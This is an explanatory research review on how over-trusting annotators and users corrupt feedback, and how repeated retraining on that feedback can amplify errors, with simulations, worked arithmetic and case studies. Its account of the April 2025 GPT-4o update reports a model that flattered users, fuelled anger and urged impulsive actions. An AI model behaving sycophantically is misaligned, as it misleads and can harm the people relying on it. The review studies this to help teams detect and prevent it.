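Annotators who review a model's suggestions are in much the same position as users who accept or edit its output. In several experiments, researchers compared annotators' decisions with trusted answers, which a product team usually lacks. Annotators ranged from correcting the suggestions carefully to accepting nearly all of them.

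Levy and colleagues asked 18 clinicians to mark the medical terms in patient notes and link each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second part of the study, most of the clinicians saw notes in which software had already marked and linked many terms. They accepted over 99% of the suggestions that were entirely correct. When a suggestion linked a term to the wrong concept, the median clinician accepted it only 17% of the time. The clinicians accepted more of the suggestions that marked the wrong stretch of text, 33% on average.

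Most of the missed errors were one clinician's mistake, but some were common to many clinicians. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested the concept "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, a heart condition. The names look right at a glance, so different people made the same mistake. The share of wrong concepts that each clinician accepted ranged from 8% to 58%, and neither extreme reflected how well that clinician had done without suggestions.

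Clinicians who saw the model's suggestions did worse on the terms it had missed. Among the harder ones, the median clinician with suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for those without. Yet all those with suggestions believed the help had made these terms easier to find. For training, these missed terms may matter more than the wrong concepts the clinicians accepted. A term that nobody marks becomes an example of text with no medical term in it, so the next model learns to skip it too.

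A model's suggestions can also correct omissions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement. Those labels correctly identified several examples the annotators had overlooked.

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) reported a more reassuring result in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They had 21 students decide whether German tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned ("comment") the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. One group worked alone, another saw suggestions from a fixed model, and a third saw suggestions from a model that learned from each student's answers in the second round. The share of suggestions that students accepted barely changed between rounds, from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from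 68% to 69% with the learning model. Students also corrected many suggestions, and those with the fixed model changed 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated".

Students with suggestions were also more accurate, at 91% and 83%, compared with 71% for those who worked alone. But the researchers measured accuracy on tweets from the models' own training data, where 94 to 97% of the suggestions were right. Students could have scored well by copying them, so the test can't show how well they caught errors. The flat acceptance rate is also weak evidence of steady checking, because any approval rate is ambiguous and this one covers only two rounds of 100 tweets. The researchers removed one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. Removing that student was sensible in a study, but a product's log may contain many such users.

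Language-model suggestions had a much stronger effect in an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In it, 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators could see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the page displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

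A team could easily mistake that agreement for quality. People who have seen the same suggestion don't give independent opinions, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality for this reason. The suggestions also raised the model's test score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

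The suggestions also changed what the excerpts appeared to show. Annotators who worked alone found 4 excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Some of the extra labels may be defensible, since the labels are partly a matter of interpretation. Either way, a model trained on them would learn GPT-4's interpretation as if people had reached it themselves.

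Much of the difference between these studies' results comes from whether annotators had something definite to check. A clinician can reread the note and see that the patient has a cough. It is harder to decide whether a remark about vaccines expresses "resilience, connection, and hope", so annotators may accept a suggestion because it is plausible. Expertise alone doesn't explain the results, because the clinicians' tendency to accept wrong suggestions was unrelated to their skill, and untrained annotators caught 82% of swapped digits.

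The German students may also have stayed alert because their model made frequent, visible mistakes. It had classified only 68% of tweets correctly in a test before the study. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Annotators in the emissions experiment who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. But Levy and colleagues found that people check less where they expect a system to succeed. In the first part of their study, clinicians chose from a list of suggested concepts or searched for a better one. When a term was one the system normally couldn't handle, they searched 82% of the time. When the researchers secretly removed the correct answer for terms it normally could handle, the clinicians searched only 73% of the time, and they correctly marked and linked 53% of those terms, compared with 76% in the other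 groups.

Checking was also the main task for all of these annotators, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy coding when the dangerous command appeared. This may partly explain why the testers caught far fewer faults than the clinicians, although the tasks differ in many other ways. The labels in a deployment training loop come from people in the testers' position, such as someone trying to finish a piece of software.

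## Testing what repeated retraining does to the model and its users

One round of biased feedback may change a model only slightly. But a deployment training loop repeats the process, and users then judge the outputs of a model trained on their earlier feedback. A team can estimate the cumulative effect before retraining, first with arithmetic and then with a simulated loop in which it knows the right answers.

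### Ten rounds on paper

Suppose a coding assistant leaves out the time zone in 10% of the tasks that need one. It correctly includes the time zone in the other 90%, but users reject some of those outputs because they got used to an earlier version of the assistant that usually left it out. The detection rate *v* and the unfamiliarity penalty *f* then determine what the next model learns.

Let *p* be the share of outputs with the error. Out of all outputs, users accept a share p(1 − v) that are wrong and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that are correct. If the next model reproduces exactly what users accepted, then:

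new p = p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The pattern is easier to see in the *odds*, the ratio of wrong outputs to correct ones, which start at 10 to 90, or 0.111:

new odds = old odds × (1 − v) / (1 − f)

Every round multiplies the odds by the same number, so the error becomes less common each round if *v* is greater than *f* and more common if *v* is smaller. With *f* at 0.10, the multiplier is 0.92 when users catch 17% of errors and 1.06 when they catch 5%. The table shows the share of outputs with the error after each number of rounds.

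| Rounds | v stays at 0.17 | v stays at 0.05 | v falls from 0.17 to 0.05 after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 24.7% | 14.3% |

When *v* falls halfway, a team that evaluated its loop after five rounds would find that retraining had removed almost a third of the errors. Users then start checking less, and by round 13 the error is more common than at the start, even though the team hasn't changed its method.

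The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the error. It starts at 89.3%, reaches 89.5% by round five, jumps to 90.3% when users become less careful, and rises to 90.4% by round ten while the error spreads. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a more general version of this result for models that learn from the outputs users pick. If users pick according to some reward, repeated retraining maximises the expected value of that reward. Here the reward is whatever makes users accept an output, including a fault they don't see.

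### What can break the calculation

The result depends heavily on *v*, which a team will know only roughly. If it measures a rate of 5% in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The error's share after ten rounds would be 20.7% if *v* is 2% and 9.0% if *v* is 11%, so the team couldn't tell whether the error was growing or shrinking.

The calculation also keeps *f* constant, although the correct version should look stranger as it becomes rarer. If *f* always equals the error's current share, then with *v* at 0.05 the error reaches 22.7% after ten rounds instead of 16.0%, and passes half of all outputs in round 14 instead of round 41. With *v* at 0.17, the result depends on how common the error is at the start. An error that starts at 10% still dies out, but one that starts at 20% takes over, even with the same users and training method.

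Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for models whose outputs gradually change what users want. If the training data consist only of outputs that users picked, the system moves toward one of several end states, in each of which a single output with an early advantage crowds out the rest. If developers add enough reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point, though that state is only as good as the reference data.

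Suppose that, in the time-zone example, only 10% of each round's training examples come from a checked outside source that always includes the time zone. With *v* at 0.05 and *f* at 0.10, the error falls to 5.7% after ten rounds instead of rising to 16.0%.

Another assumption is that each new model reproduces the mix of examples it learned from. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain when this holds. They imagine photos of hospital workers in which nothing distinguishes nurses from doctors, and two-thirds of the labels say "nurse". A model that picks labels at random in proportion to its training data will keep calling two-thirds of them nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label will call all of them nurses, and the next model will learn from those labels. Similarly, if an assistant always gave its most likely answer to a question, an error that made up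 10% of the answers in its training data would disappear, and one that made up 60% would appear every time.

Taori and Hashimoto also calculated how far such a bias can grow. In each round of their model, people label *m* new examples independently and the current model labels *k* more. If training never produces a model whose bias exceeds that of its data by more than δ, the total increase can't exceed:

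(m + k) / m × δ

Suppose δ is half a percentage point. If people label one in ten new examples, the bias can grow by at most 5 points, however many rounds of retraining there are. If they label one in a hundred, the limit is 50 points. In a product, an output that a user accepted without reading counts as the model's label, so a log of user decisions may contain very few independent human labels.

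In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a simple image classifier stayed stable, but gender bias grew in a model that labelled people's roles in photos. Text generators became more toxic and repetitive over rounds of retraining, though much less so when they sampled words instead of searching for the most likely sequence. The theory assumes that the inputs stay the same, an assumption that fails if users reword their prompts or stop using the model for certain tasks.

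Chance also matters more in small loops. If a round contains 1,000 accepted outputs of the relevant kind, random variation typically moves the error's share by about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the half-point rise expected in the first round with *v* at 0.05. A team should therefore run its simulation many times and look at the spread of results as well as the average.

For a more realistic test, the team can run its actual training code on a small scale. It starts with an old checkpoint that has a known bad habit and replaces the users with a program that accepts and rejects outputs at the measured rates. It trains for ten rounds, lowers *v* partway through, and scores each model with tests that the program can't influence. The team also needs a second run in which the program judges every output correctly. If the model gets worse in that run too, the training method is at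 least part of the cause.

### Simulations with hospital records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In this loop, a model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment, and then die. The death makes the prediction look correct in the records used to train the next model.

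The simulation works through the patients in batches. Whenever the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the program changes the outcome to "died" with a probability called *trust*. It then updates the model on the altered records and tests it on separate patients with unaltered records. Trust corresponds to 1 − v, the chance that a user accepts a wrong output. The program doesn't change the outcome when the model predicts survival for a patient who died, because Adam and colleagues assume that a patient whom treatment can't save will die whatever the model predicts.

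When there was no feedback, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did better if the researchers updated it each year than if they never did, but with feedback it did worse. In the full-trust scenario, where doctors follow every prediction, the *false positive rate* (the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death) rose uncontrollably.

A standard measure of quality, *AUC*, can fail to show this decline. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. In a test with logistic regression, a simpler model, AUC stayed level over 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but it predicted death for more of them. The researchers had reset the cutoff for predicting death after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20%,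 but they calculated the cutoff partly from altered records that counted some false alarms as deaths. Feedback did lower the random forest's AUC, however.

A coding product could have the same problem if a reviewing model still ranks risky changes above safe ones but uses the wrong cutoff for flagging them. The team should therefore track the error rate at the cutoff users face, using cases from outside the retraining loop.

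**Trust.** Adam and colleagues tried holding doctors' trust constant at levels from 0.5 to 0.9 and found that lower trust slowed the rise considerably. They also tried *conditional trust*, which falls as the model's false positive rate rises. This helped with XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, but not with the random forest. The random forest's cutoff had risen quickly, so it raised fewer false alarms on the original training patients. The simulation used those patients' records to set trust, so trust went up.

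Conditional trust is also an optimistic assumption about users. The simulated doctors respond to an error rate calculated from unaltered records, which real doctors wouldn't have. A real doctor would see patients die as the model predicted, and might well trust it more. Users of a coding assistant face a similar problem when nobody discovers the errors they accepted.

**Which data to use.** The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the latest batch, and slowest when updates used all the data, including the original training set from before deployment. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital records. Cursor has good technical reasons to train Composer on fresh data, but any training loop that discards older labels may lose the ones users gave while they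 were still checking carefully.

Adam and colleagues tested three ways to remove suspect labels from the new data before each update, and compared them with an ideal method that removes all the false labels and no others.

| What the team removes | Result |
|---|---|
| Every patient for whom the model predicted death | Closest to the ideal |
| A random selection of recorded deaths, to offset the increase since deployment | Nearly as good |
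| The same kind of excess, starting with the predictions of death that the model was least sure of | Worse than random removal |

Filtering out the model's least confident predictions is meant to remove those most likely to be wrong. This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that the patients don't change over time, and Adam and colleagues suspect that at least one of these assumptions failed. Removing every predicted death needs neither assumption, but it discards many correct labels. It also improved AUC when there was no feedback loop, so part of its success may be specific to these data.

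A product team can't copy the winning method directly. The closest equivalent would be to discard every output whose only evidence of being correct is that a user accepted it, and in many products that is most of the logged outputs. The result is more useful as a warning against filtering labels by the model's own confidence, because a model may be very confident about an error that users have approved thousands of times.

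**Detecting the loop.** Adam and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that looks for an increase in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. With 1,000 training patients and a false positive rate of 20%, the test detected the loop after 20 new patients, before the false positive rate had risen. With 100 training patients, it took 30 new patients, and by then the false positive rate was 45.6%. In a product, the equivalent test would look for growing agreement between users and the model. But agreement also grows when the model improves, so the team needs independently checked cases to distinguish improvement from the loop.

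Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. On simple artificial data, the model got worse at first but later recovered, because correct labels also kept accumulating.

Useful predictions can also damage the training data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the patient's record combines alarming test results with survival. The next model learns to underestimate the danger of such results. A coding assistant could learn to stop giving good warnings in the same way. If it flags a risky change and the developer fixes it, the log contains no failure, so the warning looks unnecessary.

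In one simulation, where only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell from 44% to 27%, and performance then roughly levelled off. Successful warnings may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of correctly cleared patients, to represent neglect. Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had received an intervention and tried removing those patients from the data, but neither fully restored the model's performance. The record of interventions is still worth keeping, because without it a team can't tell a false alarm from a warning that worked.

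### When measured error falls to zero

The hospital simulations compare the model with outcomes the researchers know. If a company compares its model only with its own log, the model can look far better. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) demonstrate this in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*. One of their examples is a model that predicts house prices. If buyers treat its predictions as the right price, later sales will match them, and the model will seem to be getting more accurate.

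The simulation's two main settings are how many of the predictions people use and how closely they follow them. When simulated people followed every prediction exactly, the gap between predicted and recorded values shrank toward zero. When they used all the predictions but strayed far from them, the gap kept growing. When they used only 10% of the predictions, the gap stayed about the same.

Veprikov and colleagues prove conditions under which the gap must eventually vanish or grow without limit, and most of the combinations they simulated moved in one of those directions. They used artificial data and simple linear models, so the speed of the change is weak evidence of how fast a language model would change. But the case in which the gap vanishes applies directly to labels derived from usage, because if users accept everything, the model's output matches its log perfectly, whatever the quality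 of its work.

### A simulated year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a loop much closer to current products. Small language models attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study included 127 runs across two kinds of task, and some runs lasted a simulated year. The models initially averaged about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of shopping tasks that they never trained on.

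When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts using the user's comments, the average score across the year-long runs reached 52 around day 6, which would have looked like a success in a one-week trial. But the score fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. One version counted politeness as approval, so it would record a success when a shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without buying anything. Three of the five runs with this judge fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night, having trained on one to three failures mislabeled as successes. They never recovered, because a model that has stopped completing purchases produces mostly failures to learn from.

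The odds calculation assumes that each round has plenty of examples, so it would not predict such a sudden collapse. These runs had at most six examples on the first night, so one bad example could make up most of the training. Of the 20 runs with judges that read users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of the seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never received any examples. A new product or a rarely used feature could have a similar problem, though a larger model that trains on far more data should be less fragile.

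An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs with this judge scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that trained on true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their training examples were failures. These runs had received only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with a perfect judge. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline. Limiting the runs with a perfect judge to two examples a day would test this explanation.

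Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the outcome. In a second set of tasks, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders in a database they couldn't see. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the examples the judge accepted were failures. In v = a × d, *d* is close to zero for a failure the user can't see, so more attention wouldn't raise the detection rate.

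The larger of the two models completed 23% of the test tasks before this training and 4% after 30 days. Its score still fell to 13% when it trained only on verified successes, so bad labels can't explain the whole decline. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. About three-quarters of the verified successes came from airline tasks, and performance on phone support, which the model never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%.

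Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training examples ended with lower scores (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation arises because a collapsed model produces more failures. Nearly all the improvement in the shop came from learning to finish a purchase, a much simpler skill than writing sound code. The simulated users followed the same rules throughout each run, so the models collapsed without any change in how users reacted.

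### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare account of user feedback going wrong in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

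The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

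A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main reward signal doesn't change. Suppose that signal scores an honest answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.20 higher. If ratings make up a fraction *w* of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.10(1 − w) − 0.20w, or 0.10 − 0.30w. Once ratings make up more than a third of the reward, training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

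Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they partly repeat the signal used in training. If people rate flattery highly, flattery will raise both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it.

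By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had contributed to the problem but also helped reveal it. People can rate a single pleasant reply differently from how they judge the model after a weekend of flattery.

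The case is good evidence that an update that includes a reward based on user ratings can pass an A/B test and still be bad. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the damage, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes their effects cautiously. It also isn't evidence of co-adaptation. The new model was in general use for only a few days, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had become less careful or learned to like flattery. They may have preferred agreeable answers all along. OpenAI wrote in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That is a reason to study such changes, but the post includes no measurements of them.

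### Following users and the model together

Limited searches found no study that follows the same users through successive retrainings and measures how their checking and preferences change along with the model. One may exist, perhaps inside a company that retrains models on their own use. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI adapt to each other, calls genuinely mutual adaptation "rare and recent". It also reports that few researchers test whether people and AI work better together over time as both adapt.

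Several studies cover part of the question. Suhr and Artzi's card-game experiment tracked both the players and the model, but it measured how well players gave instructions and not how well they noticed errors. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than from personalisation. The personalised models drew on earlier conversations or a questionnaire, but the researchers did not retrain them on the participants' feedback.

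*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) covers a longer period. It looks for a loss of variety in the ideas that 167,062 people discussed in WildChat conversations over a year when OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data include both users and successive models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much those users' conversations influenced the later versions. A loss of variety also wouldn't show whether people had started to miss more errors.

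*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) shows mathematically that when people's decisions train the next model, performance can settle at different levels. In an experiment, 1,408 people made decisions that could train the next model, on a task with known answers. They could improve on the model's recommendations at many levels of model quality, but would have done better if they had followed the recommendations rationally. Paying them for good decisions had no detectable benefit, so a bonus for careful feedback may not fix a team's labels.

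Users can also adapt in ways that have little to do with checking. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models people who change their circumstances after an automated system rejects them, for example for a loan. As more people meet the standard, retraining tends to raise it, and later applicants have to do more to meet it. This is co-adaptation, but the applicants are trying to get a favourable decision from the model, whereas users of a coding assistant are supposed to judge its work.

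A company could study co-adaptation in its own product by randomly assigning new users to three groups. One group would keep the same checkpoint throughout, another would get models retrained on that group's feedback, and the third would get models retrained on independently checked labels. Every month, the company would show each group the same kinds of planted errors and unfamiliar correct outputs to measure *v* and *f*.

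If *v* falls by the same amount in all three groups, the cause is probably experience with the assistant. If it falls more in both groups with retrained models, users may be responding to the models becoming more reliable. If it falls most in the group that supplies the feedback for its own model, the feedback loop is probably contributing.

At the end, the team should give the first and last checkpoints from the feedback group to both experienced users and newcomers, and score the users' finished work with independent tests. If newcomers also do better work with the last checkpoint, the model has improved. If only the people whose feedback trained it do better, they and the model have adapted to each other.

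## Judging how much the feedback still tells you

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from *implicit feedback*, even before users adapt to the model. Implicit feedback consists of remarks people make without being asked for a rating, such as "that's not what I asked." Most of the evidence comes from public chat logs, but it is directly relevant to product teams deciding which signals to keep.

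### Evidence that the signal is noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the latter from a site people use mainly to compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half the messages contained feedback. Users rephrased their request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing, but rarely praised an answer.

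Praise could also be misleading, and it can mean different things in different products. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users tended to praise the model for complying with an improper request. In LMSYS, these prompts also had the lowest average quality, since many were attempts to make the model break its rules. In WildChat, they had the highest average quality, perhaps because people who set clear, difficult tasks were praising good answers.

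Liu and colleagues tested the feedback as training material by having GPT-4o-mini write better answers for conversations in which the user had complained. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each kind of answer and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

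| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. A simpler method, which encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones, also gave mixed results. With LMSYS feedback, it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

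Some of this noise may come from the software that classifies the messages. On the fully labelled conversations, the team's automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Tone is also hard to classify. Kongsilp had a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, write several kinds of user reactions and then classify them. It classified about half of the polite complaints and half of the sarcastic remarks as approval.

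### Evidence that model judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it hides the benefit. They started with 500 hard requests, such as programming and maths problems, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers by swapping a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. For example, it might remove the condition from a database command so that the command deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short comment, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error.

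Two models revised each faulty answer, once with the comment and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Model that revised the answer | Planted errors, no comment | Planted errors, with comment | Real conversations, no feedback | Real conversations, with feedback |
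|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 49.2% | 80.8% | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the smaller model on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is large either way. Less specific comments helped less. Comments that explained the fix raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller, while comments that only called the answer wrong raised it by about 3 and 10. A rejected edit in a product log is like the least specific comment, because it doesn't identify the fault.

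Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions directly, this time without seeing the feedback. On the real conversations, it preferred the larger model's revision without feedback in 55% of cases and its revision with feedback in 33%. That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the issue, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed it. Gemini preferred that revision in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

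When planted errors were the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and the judge seems to give too much weight to polish. In one test, the larger model revised a second time the answers that still had errors, both with and without feedback. The judge preferred the version without feedback in 57% of cases and the version with feedback in 29%.

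Models may also be poor judges of problems they can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen3-8B revisions, one written with feedback and one without, in which only the one written with feedback had fixed a planted error. Gemini picked the corrected revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed the feedback comment to fix it. A team that relies on a model judge could therefore reject improvements that it needed users to point out.

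### Weak points in the reply

The judge that decided whether an issue was resolved was given the feedback, and so was the model that wrote the better-scoring revision. The score therefore partly measures how closely a revision follows the feedback. If a user wrongly asks for an outdated function, a revision that adds it can count as a success. The judge that compared revisions was not given the feedback, so the two judges could disagree even if neither made a mistake.

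Human checks support the resolution scores much better for planted errors than for real conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 between people and the automatic check on planted errors but only 0.24 on a sample of 65 real cases. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all cases get the same verdict. Still, a value this low leaves the 34% and 54% figures uncertain, because the same check selected the cases in which the judge was supposed to prefer the feedback-informed answer. The human annotators also couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors.

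The planted-error experiment also assumes that the user has already noticed the fault and describes it correctly, so it measures how useful a correction is but not how often people make one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether a model could use a comment to revise one answer. They did not train a model on the feedback, though they expect their findings to hold in training.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Its method shows a model the user's reply to an answer and calculates how seeing the reply changes the probability the model gives each word in that answer. Training then makes a word more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it. For example, if a user replies "I said YES or NO only" to "YES, water is wet", the words after "YES" become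 less likely.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, selected because they contained feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. When it was trained on the same number of unselected conversations, the scores were 50.7 and 84.5, and its score on difficult maths and coding requests fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Messages unrelated to the answer barely changed the model's word probabilities. Real feedback can improve a model, but the gains were modest and depended partly on choosing conversations that contained feedback.

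### How both sides can be right

A result from Liu and colleagues supports part of the reply. On LMSYS, a reward model (a model that scores answers) rated the complaint-informed answer above the one written from the request alone in only 19% of cases. The figure rose to 48% when the reward model also had the complaint. The evaluation method clearly mattered, but even with the complaint included, the feedback-informed answers did only about as well as the others.

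The two teams also selected feedback differently. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That helps in this conversation, but a model that learns from it might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback that wouldn't help other people with the same question, and it kept only 48% of the feedback. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind, which may be one reason their models did worse on requests that were already clear.

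An explicit correction can contain information the model lacks, such as the fact that a company has retired an interface, while acceptance or silence may contain almost none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that users dislike the answers they don't copy, because users copy an answer only if they like it and also take the trouble to act. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up message may just continue the task rather than give feedback.

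Adaptation changes how often each signal appears in the log. As people check less, they silently accept some errors they would once have corrected. As they learn to write clearer requests, they need to rephrase less often. Results from one month's log therefore may not apply to the same product a year later, even if each kind of message still means what it did.

### Recording the verdict and its fairness separately

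A useful precaution is to store the user's opinion separately from whether it was right. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, does this for 125,528 coding conversations with senior software engineers at the team's own company. A model labels each user message as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work, and records in a separate field whether that verdict was fair.

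| User's verdict | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Good example to imitate | Dangerous, so never use it as a good example |
| Negative | Good example of what to avoid | Give it less weight or discard it |

In one of the labelling guide's examples, a function calls itself and has no stopping condition. The user glances at its first line and approves the broken code, writing "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." In another, a user blames the assistant for failing to read a file, but the assistant couldn't read it because a different program had locked it.

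Under the guide, the labelling model should also choose "neutral" when it is unsure. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" doesn't count as approval, because the user hasn't commented on the result of Scenario A. After the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A team that counted every neutral message as approval would have added about 22 positive labels for each one the users gave.

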